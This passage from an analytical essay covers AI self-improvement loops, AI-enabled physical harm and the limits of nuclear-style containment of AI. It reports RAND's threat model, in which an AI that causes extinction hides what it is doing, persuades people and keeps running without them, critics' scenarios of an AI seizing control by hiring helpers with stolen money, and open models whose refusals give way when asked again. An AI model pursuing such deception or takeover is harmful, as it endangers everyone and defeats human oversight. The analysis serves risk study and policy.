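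Anthropic's other figures also suggest a strengthening loop. Claude now writes a much larger share of the company's code and leads a much larger share of its research. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that each engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, an Anthropic model made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. But an increase in code doesn't imply an equal increase in progress, and Anthropic was measuring its own product.

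In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) proposes a reproduction number for AI research that is very similar to *k*. Suppose a small improvement in AI could make research 3% more productive, but only half of this gain survives testing and reaches the next system. If the same improvement also makes further progress 1% harder, the reproduction number is 1.5%/1%, or 1.5. The effects of an improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next if this number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

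In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing this number, so fast progress is not evidence that AI's self-improvement is self-sustaining. A lack of visible acceleration doesn't rule it out either, because the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

The delay between making an improvement and using it in the next system also limits how fast capability can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the extra capability can't double faster than about every ten months, however quickly the research goes. The delay slows growth in roughly the way delayed neutrons did in the Chicago reactor. If developers cut the delay to a week, the minimum doubling time would fall to 12 days.

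Watching each company separately could also miss the threshold of 1. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and each also gains 0.3 from the other's improvements through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

### Software and factories

Companies can also use AI to get more hardware. Better AI brings in money, which pays for chips and power stations, which make better AI possible. This is already happening at individual companies. Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic loop to be slower than the software loop, but it could remove the hardware bottleneck.

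So far, software and hardware have improved at similar speeds. The training time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019, when the model was released, and 2026, halving about every nine months. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. But software could speed up more than hardware, because developers can install a better algorithm on every computer they own in a day, while a new chip factory takes about three years to build.

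A factory loop could still grow much faster than today's economy. Suppose robots could run mines, factories and power stations, and build an equal number of new ones in a year. Industry would then double every year, whereas the world economy now takes more than twenty. If energy use doubled too, in nine years it would reach the 500-fold increase that produced 4°C of warming in Freitas's model. Solar power would delay the warming, because much of the sunlight would have heated the ground anyway, but the panels would need more and more land.

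A factory loop also gives people more chances to intervene, because construction is visible and needs permission. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A software loop could run in existing buildings, but it would still depend on hardware. Some algorithms are useful only in very large models, so an AI system that invented them on fixed hardware might be unable to use them.

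The table compares how long each process would take to grow from 1% to 100% of its limit. For the Chicago Pile, the limit is the 200 watts its operators chose. The time for factories is based on an assumed rate of one doubling a year.

| Process | What stops it | Time from 1% to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Pile | Control rods | 13 minutes |
| Slammer | Network capacity, then a shortage of vulnerable computers | About a minute at its initial speed |
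| Grey goo, copying speed only | Running out of living matter | 11 minutes |
| Grey goo, with Freitas's heat limit at 300 kelvin | Waste heat | About 7 months |
| Software loop | Hardware, tasks that need people, or ideas that get harder to find | Unknown |
| Factory loop | Construction time, materials, energy and waste heat | 6.6 years |

The warning time for the software loop is unknown. Nobody knows how good software can get on existing hardware, so nobody could tell when it had reached 1% of that limit. The best early sign would be the strength of the loop, measured from one generation of AI to the next, but measuring it requires information only AI companies have. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much these companies spend on running AI models for their own research, although OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to AI coding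 had grown a hundredfold in six months.

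## Whether information alone can cause physical harm

Strictly speaking, information alone never causes physical harm, because something else has to turn it into physical damage. The information can be a command that operates a machine (such as a false command to a dam), instructions that people carry out, or a message used to persuade or pay someone to act. It is therefore more useful to ask how much else an attacker needs.

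### Commands to machines

The best-known attack of this kind is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010 and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. At Natanz in Iran, it reached the equipment controlling the gas centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium. The worm changed the centrifuges' speed until many broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

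The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges after the Stuxnet attack. Iran had spares, and estimates of the delay to its nuclear programme range from almost nothing to about two years. Stuxnet infected around 100,000 computers worldwide, but it acted only on equipment set up like that at Natanz. Nobody is known to have died. Each centrifuge holds very little gas, so a broken one does not endanger a city.

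On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The companies restored it within one to six hours by sending crews to close the breakers by hand, although some of their control centres still weren't working fully two months later.

Hand-operated breakers may have saved lives after the attack on Ukraine's grid, since a more modern grid that nobody could operate by hand might have taken much longer to recover. When a winter storm left parts of Texas without power for days in February 2021, the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from the cold.

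NotPetya did far more financial damage than either of these attacks. Attackers spread it in June 2017 through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the American and British governments identified them as the Russian military. It made computers unusable and quickly reached multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and spent ten days reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, while its staff did much of their work by hand. Maersk could rebuild its network partly because a power cut in Ghana had taken one essential server offline before the attack reached it.

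None of these three attacks has a confirmed death toll, whereas the 1984 gas leak at the Bhopal pesticide factory killed at least 3,787 people by the state government's count, and perhaps 15,000 or more. The factory's owner settled for $470 million in 1989. NotPetya cost about ten times the amount of that settlement after adjusting for inflation, so financial losses are a poor guide to how many people an event kills.

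Death tolls differ partly because the targets differ. About 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped at Bhopal, next to a crowded city, and a false command that released the same gas would have killed the same people. In 2017, malicious software in the emergency shutdown controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant triggered a harmless shutdown, which led engineers to discover it.

Attacks on computers have also contributed to deaths less directly. After criminals disabled a London blood-testing service in 2024, a hospital trust concluded that a long wait for a test result had contributed to one patient's death. The record so far suggests that deadly attacks through computers are rare and difficult, but three famous cases can't show how much harm the worst attack would do.

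### Why a bomb design is not a bomb

Instructions are limited in a different way, because following them takes tacit knowledge. Most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't write instructions that would let a beginner ride one on the first try.

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. They drew on the history of several countries' programmes and interviews with American designers. They concluded that if everyone stopped designing the weapons and the last designers died, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the bomb rather than copy it.

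The physicists who built the first bomb also underestimated the practical work. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the study, describes the first plan for the laboratory at Los Alamos, which provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, because tasks that had looked simple on paper needed whole teams of engineers, chemists and metalworkers.

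Copying the bomb was not much easier. In a newspaper article from the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi describe how the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

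Skill accounts for only part of those four years, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* describes two cases that separate skill from materials somewhat better. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore, whose designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one did not knock down the tower holding the device. But they were deliberately trying new designs, so lack of skill may not be the only reason they failed. Pakistan reportedly received both bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs from China in 1982, and Dennis thinks this hardly sped up its programme.

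He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. This seems right, and the delay gives other governments time to notice. MacKenzie and Spinardi add that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

AI might reduce the delay. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) suggests that language models could guide less experienced staff through work that used to require experts. It also cites a more optimistic argument that governments will struggle to absorb AI into weapons programmes, as they have struggled with earlier technologies. However good its guidance, a language model can't supply plutonium or enriched uranium. Biological weapons need no such rare material, so whether a lack of skill is a real obstacle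 matters more for them.

*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that people rely too much on the claim that making biological weapons requires hands-on skill that written instructions can't convey. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His success shows that some people can do such work, but not how many others tried and gave up, and making explosives takes different skills from growing viruses. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths.

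### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence. In the study, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters companies use to block dangerous requests.

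The tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus used in gene therapy as a safe substitute. Nobody taught the participants the procedures or told them which materials to choose. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person.

The AI group did better on other measures. 68.8% of them succeeded in growing human cells, against 55.3% of the others. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success anywhere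 from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of participants to complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that AI doesn't help.

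The trial provides mixed evidence for the idea of tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because a video can show the hand movements. But more than half the group without AI managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher.

A real attacker would also have to find a laboratory and buy the materials, both of which the trial supplied. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might be better at getting useful answers from a model.

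In the invented example about Joy's argument, a million people have dangerous knowledge, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and the yearly chance of a successful attack is 1%. Multiplying the success rate by the estimated 1.4 raises that chance to 1.4%, and using the top of the interval raises it to 2.6%. AI could also increase the number of attempts, since people in the AI group were more likely to start the tasks.

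Stronger models have appeared since the trial. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

The system card doesn't contradict the trial, because a well-resourced group can employ trained people who recognise a model's mistakes. The models in the trial often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar trial of novices with 2026 models, so the 1.4 is a result from mid-2025, not an estimate of the current risk.

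### RAND's study of extinction

The research organisation RAND considered a much larger harm, human extinction, in its May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would try.

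RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, because people are so numerous and spread out.

The team could not rule out pathogens as a cause of human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore have to design and release a disease and also reach the communities that had isolated themselves.

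The third route was deliberate warming. Ordinary carbon dioxide emissions would leave some places habitable, but industry can make much more powerful greenhouse gases that last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of these could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the report calls this a true extinction threat but says it is unclear how AI would contribute. Somebody would have to run chemical plants on an enormous scale and hide their purpose.

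Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any route:

1. The goal of causing extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing.
4. The ability to keep running after the people who maintain it have died.

The fourth requirement, which is easy to overlook, is that the AI can keep running without people. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and repairs, so an AI that killed the engineers too early would soon stop working. The team still thought someone might build an AI that met all four requirements, possibly by accident. They recommended AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the dangerous gases and better pandemic monitoring, but did not think people should stop developing AI.

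In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that an advanced AI need not limit itself to three methods that people have thought of. It also argues that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction does, citing the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI in control, it argues, could cause extinction later.

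The first objection is reasonable, though it would apply to any list of methods. The Rotterdam comparison is weaker, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb the next city. An AI would need its own physical threat, so it would still need machines or human helpers. The Observatory suggests that an AI could steal money to hire the helpers.

### Persuading and paying people

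Human recruiters already cause physical damage from a distance by messaging people who carry it out. In March 2024, men recruited through Telegram messages on behalf of Russia's Wagner Group set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine, causing about £1 million of damage. The recruiters could offer money, so they didn't need to be especially persuasive. But their messages also helped prosecutors convict the men.

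How well AI persuades people without paying them is easier to test. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, whose results challenged Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about persuasion, have since revised their paper and added a follow-up. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. The table gives the average change compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

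| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped to choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. They improved afterwards by so little that it could have been due to chance.

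The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims, and people could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

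In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity, but in this experiment its staff were messaging paid study participants by text, which is not how charities usually raise money.

Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

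Giving away pennies that a researcher has just handed over is very different from helping with a crime. The fading of the effect also protects people less than it may seem to, because someone who wants a single irreversible act needs it to last only until the act is done.

A large audience might help an AI recruit accomplices more than great skill would, but recruiting on a large scale is hard to do without anyone noticing. To use invented numbers, suppose one person in 100,000 would agree to do something dangerous for a stranger. An AI that talked to 10 million people would find 100 of them, but it would also have approached 9,999,900 who refused. If even one in 10,000 of those told the police, there would be about 1,000 reports.

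Words can also harm the person who reads them. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI, alleging that months of conversations with ChatGPT had encouraged him to kill himself. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. If the parents are right, his death is closer to harm from information alone than anything RAND studied, because it required neither an accomplice nor control over machinery. It would also have resulted from months of repeated contact, whereas the conversations in the persuasion experiments lasted about 14 minutes.

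### What robots and automated laboratories would change

Automation can turn instructions that require skilled people into commands that a machine carries out. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a PCR machine, and staff only have to learn how to use it.

The trial's results allow a rough estimate of how much automating laboratory work could matter. A 6.6% success rate over three tasks corresponds to an independent chance of about 40% on each. If machines raised all three chances to 90%, 73% of people would complete the sequence. If they raised only one, the figure would be about 15%. Partial automation would help much less because the remaining manual tasks would still stop most people. Hong and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to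 AI combined with tools that automate laboratory work.

Companies already run laboratories where robots carry out experiments that customers order by computer. These laboratories remove some of the protection that tacit knowledge provides, but their owners can check who the customers are, refuse suspicious orders and keep records. Nobody can apply such checks to a person working alone at a bench. The checks would stop helping if the equipment became cheap enough for anyone to buy.

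Robots would also make two of RAND's four requirements easier to meet, since an AI that controlled enough of them would need fewer human helpers and might maintain its own power supply. This is still far off. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, or one for every 1,700 people, and most of them do a single job in a factory and can't repair a power line or replace a transformer.

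Ordinary machines that accept remote commands are a more immediate concern. In 2015 two security researchers showed that they could interfere with a moving Jeep over the internet, and its manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Engineers can reduce this danger as they do for a dam gate, with mechanical limits that no command can override. For example, a household robot can have motors too weak to crush anyone, but a robot that lifts patients out of bed needs stronger ones.

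## Whether dangerous information can be counted and contained

A mechanical stop on a dam gate can protect the valley below from any command sent to the gate, but nothing similar makes plutonium safe in the hands of someone who wants a bomb. Governments instead try to keep plutonium away from such people, and they have had more success than they expected. According to the magazine Asterisk, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, thought eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973, but only two of them, China and Israel, did.

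Part of the reason, as Joy said, is that the materials are rare. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and concentrating it takes halls full of centrifuges. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so somebody has to make it in a reactor and separate it from the spent fuel. Both materials are radioactive, so instruments can identify them and measure how much there is.

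Scarcity doesn't explain everything, because Sweden, Japan and Australia were also on McNamara's list and could probably have built bombs if they had wanted to. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals but worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and their talks led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

### What a nuclear inspector checks

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb.

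| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 months from spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal |
| Less enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The times assume that the country has already built and tested everything else it needs. They matter because an inspector who visits once a year could arrive far too late to catch a theft of plutonium metal. A typical inspection includes several checks:

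1. Compare the plant's records with the reports that the country has sent to the agency.
2. Count items such as fuel assemblies, and test some of them in case they are dummies.
3. Weigh or measure powders and liquids, and send samples to a laboratory.
4. Look for broken seals on containers and review the footage from cameras.
5. Wipe surfaces to pick up traces of material that the country hasn't declared.

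The inspector can then work out whether anything is missing. Suppose a plant starts the period with 60 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 50. It should have 50 kilograms left. If the inspector finds only 44, then 6 kilograms are unaccounted for. They might be stuck in the pipes, or somebody might have taken them.

This arithmetic works best for things inspectors can count one by one. If a large plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. A thief who took a little at a time could keep the loss within that error, which is one reason inspectors also use seals and cameras. Countries can also cheat in other ways, such as borrowing material from another plant until the inspector leaves.

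A bomb can also be made with less than the significant quantity. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted this figure, it would have to carry out about twice as many inspections, and it is already short of money. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center repeats an argument for cutting the agency's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium figure to 1 kilogram.

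Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) nevertheless calls the agency's record extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception. Inspectors concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq worked on a bomb elsewhere. The agency caught North Korea breaking the rules but couldn't stop it from building weapons. Countries that already have the bomb face much weaker checks. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency's conclusions for 2024 covered only selected facilities in the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states.

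### Stealing a file

None of this accounting would reveal the theft of an AI model. As with a copied genetic sequence, the original stays in place, so the company still has as many files as before. The thief could make a thousand more copies from a single stolen one.

People can also destroy nuclear material, whereas deleting one copy of a file leaves any other copies intact. The IAEA stops inspecting material that a country has used up or diluted until it is no longer useful for a weapon. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and American power stations burned the diluted uranium as fuel.

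A large model's size does help its owner protect it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, about 300 million times as much data as the 1918 influenza genome. Someone could email the genome unnoticed, but sending a terabyte over a connection of one gigabit per second takes more than two hours. In 2025 Anthropic introduced limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights. If the limit were one megabyte per second, stealing a terabyte would take nearly 12 days.

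The limit makes stealing weights more like stealing plutonium, because the thief needs time and may attract attention. It also has the same weakness as nuclear accounting, since a patient thief could take a little each day and hide it among ordinary traffic. An employee might also carry the weights out on a drive. A rival can also train its own model on the answers the original gives to customers, without stealing the weights. This method, called distillation, usually produces an imperfect copy.

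In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them where anyone could download them, without breaking into Meta's computers.

### Chips as a point of control

AI companies also need specialised chips to train and run their models, and chips are much easier to count than files. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can use these chips to control AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, in buildings that use enough electricity to be conspicuous. Whoever has a chip can stop others from using it by unplugging it, and two people can't use its full power at the same time. Officials can count the chips and look up how fast each one is.

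They rated compute and the other things involved in making a model on four properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Easy to keep from others | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Easy to measure | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements, but the contrast between the first column and the others is hard to dispute. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that AI chip production is more concentrated than the nuclear industry. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters have agreed to control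 has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. If a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses 40% of that capacity for useful work, 10,000 chips could finish the training in about two months. An official who knows that a company has only 100 such chips can be fairly confident that it isn't training a model of that size, because the training would take about 17 years.

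Sastry and colleagues acknowledge limits to this approach. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium. Counting chips also does little to reveal someone who has stolen a finished model, since running a model takes few chips. A small, specialised model can be dangerous without needing many chips.

### What export controls and cheaper training have shown

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have taken many of the chips there anyway. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024. Even 10,000 would be enough for the two-month training run in the example. The range is so wide because nobody tracks chips the way the IAEA tracks plutonium. Sastry and colleagues suggested an international register of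 chips, and the lack of one is due more to policy than to physical obstacles.

Governments also treat chips as ordinary goods, which they would not do with plutonium. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip that export controls had covered, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

Improvements in training efficiency are a more serious problem for the argument, because they let a given number of chips train increasingly capable models. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That is about 28% of the figure for GPT-4, so the same 10,000 chips could train it in 17 days. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

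This makes it hard to set a significant quantity for computing. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took more than this, while Kimi K2.5, a much more capable model, took less. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every nine months, as it did for matching GPT-2, officials would have to lower the threshold by a factor of 2.5 each year to keep covering models with that ability. Better designs have also reduced the plutonium in a bomb, but the IAEA's figures for uranium have not changed since 1980.

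The largest models still need more computing power than ever, so controlling chips can affect who builds the next one. Chip controls are much less useful for permanently keeping an existing level of ability from anyone.

### How far behind open models are

The remaining delay is easiest to see in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The leading ones now come mostly from Chinese companies, which have had to work under the export controls. Researchers measure the delay by finding how long ago the best closed models were about as good.

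| Who measured it | Abilities tested | Period or date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber | January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | October 2026 | 6–7 |

Epoch AI's figure of four months depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months. Epoch AI also thinks both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on tests their developers haven't seen, and companies sometimes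 keep their best closed models private.

The cyber figures are more relevant to security. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a longer simulated attack, it matched one released just under seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model for cyber work, though well behind the strongest American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the lag of GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, as six to seven months, so it isn't clear that the gap is still closing.

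Export controls, the cost of training and the secrecy of American companies have together produced a short delay compared with the four years the Soviet Union took to copy the atomic bomb. This doesn't show that the controls have failed, because nobody knows what the lag would be without them.

Even a lag of a few months can be useful. AISI describes it as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses before the same ability reaches people who face no safeguards. Companies can watch how customers use a closed model, block harmful requests and ban users, but they can't do this when someone runs a model on their own computer. The open models AISI tested rarely refused to help with an attack, and when they did, asking again was enough to get past the refusal.

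Publishing weights has benefits, including for defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive argues that the model that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both are probably right about the organisations they have in mind, since Hugging Face has plenty of engineers, unlike most hospitals.

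### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn disagree with the suggestion, made by several AI leaders, that AI needs its own version of the IAEA. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), they argue that the nuclear system is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but smuggling already weakens export controls on them, and Chinese companies may eventually make equally good chips. In their view, export controls can delay the spread of a technology but can't prevent it.

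They also give two reasons that have little to do with physical materials. AI is useful in almost every industry, so restricting it sacrifices more benefits than restricting uranium does. A country also gains enormously from having even one crude nuclear bomb, whereas the value of AI rises gradually as it improves. They would rather build on bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for things that many people already have.

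*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes the analogy much further. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want governments to track AI chips as they track fissile material and to protect model weights from theft. They also propose a counterpart to nuclear deterrence for rivalry between great powers, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

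In nuclear deterrence, neither side attacks because the other would strike back. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that saw a rival racing to build a superintelligence would sabotage the project before it succeeded, with a cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

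The sabotage that MAIM relies on depends on physical facts, even though the fear behind it doesn't depend on any resemblance between chips and uranium. A saboteur needs a target that is easy to find and hard to move, such as a data centre of several hundred megawatts. Destroying it would stop the work there but wouldn't destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere. The saboteur also has to know when to act, which is harder than recognising a nuclear explosion because a bid for dominance may look much like ordinary product development. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting the threshold for action among the problems with no neat technical solution.

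Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She found that critics usually object to copying nuclear institutions, but that many writers instead use the history as a source of concepts for analysing rivalry, warnings about what failed, and precedents for proposals that would otherwise sound absurd. AI doesn't have to closely resemble a nuclear weapon for the history to be useful in these ways.

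In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, apparently because it expected the plan to preserve America's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both sides could destroy each other and each saw an advantage in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If this explanation is right, China would probably reject an AI treaty that froze an American lead, whether the technology was physical or digital.

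The table sorts some of the main claims by what they need in order to be true.

| Claim | What it needs | Does AI have to resemble nuclear material? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors could confirm who has a dangerous model | Copies that people can count | Yes, and it doesn't |
| Governments can limit who trains the largest models | Scarce, traceable chips with few makers | Yes, and for now it partly does |
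| The threat of sabotage can deter a race | States that fear each other, and targets they can find and damage | Partly |
| Rivals will reject a plan that locks in one side's lead | Distrust between states | No |
| Secret projects leak | Spies and talkative staff | No |
| Developers should show that a system is safe before using it | A regulator with expertise and legal power | No |

Hatz also points out that Hiroshima gave governments a shared idea of what they were trying to prevent, whereas no comparable event has produced agreement about AI. Scarce chips would therefore not be enough for an effective treaty, just as scarce uranium was not enough in 1946.

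### What people can take back

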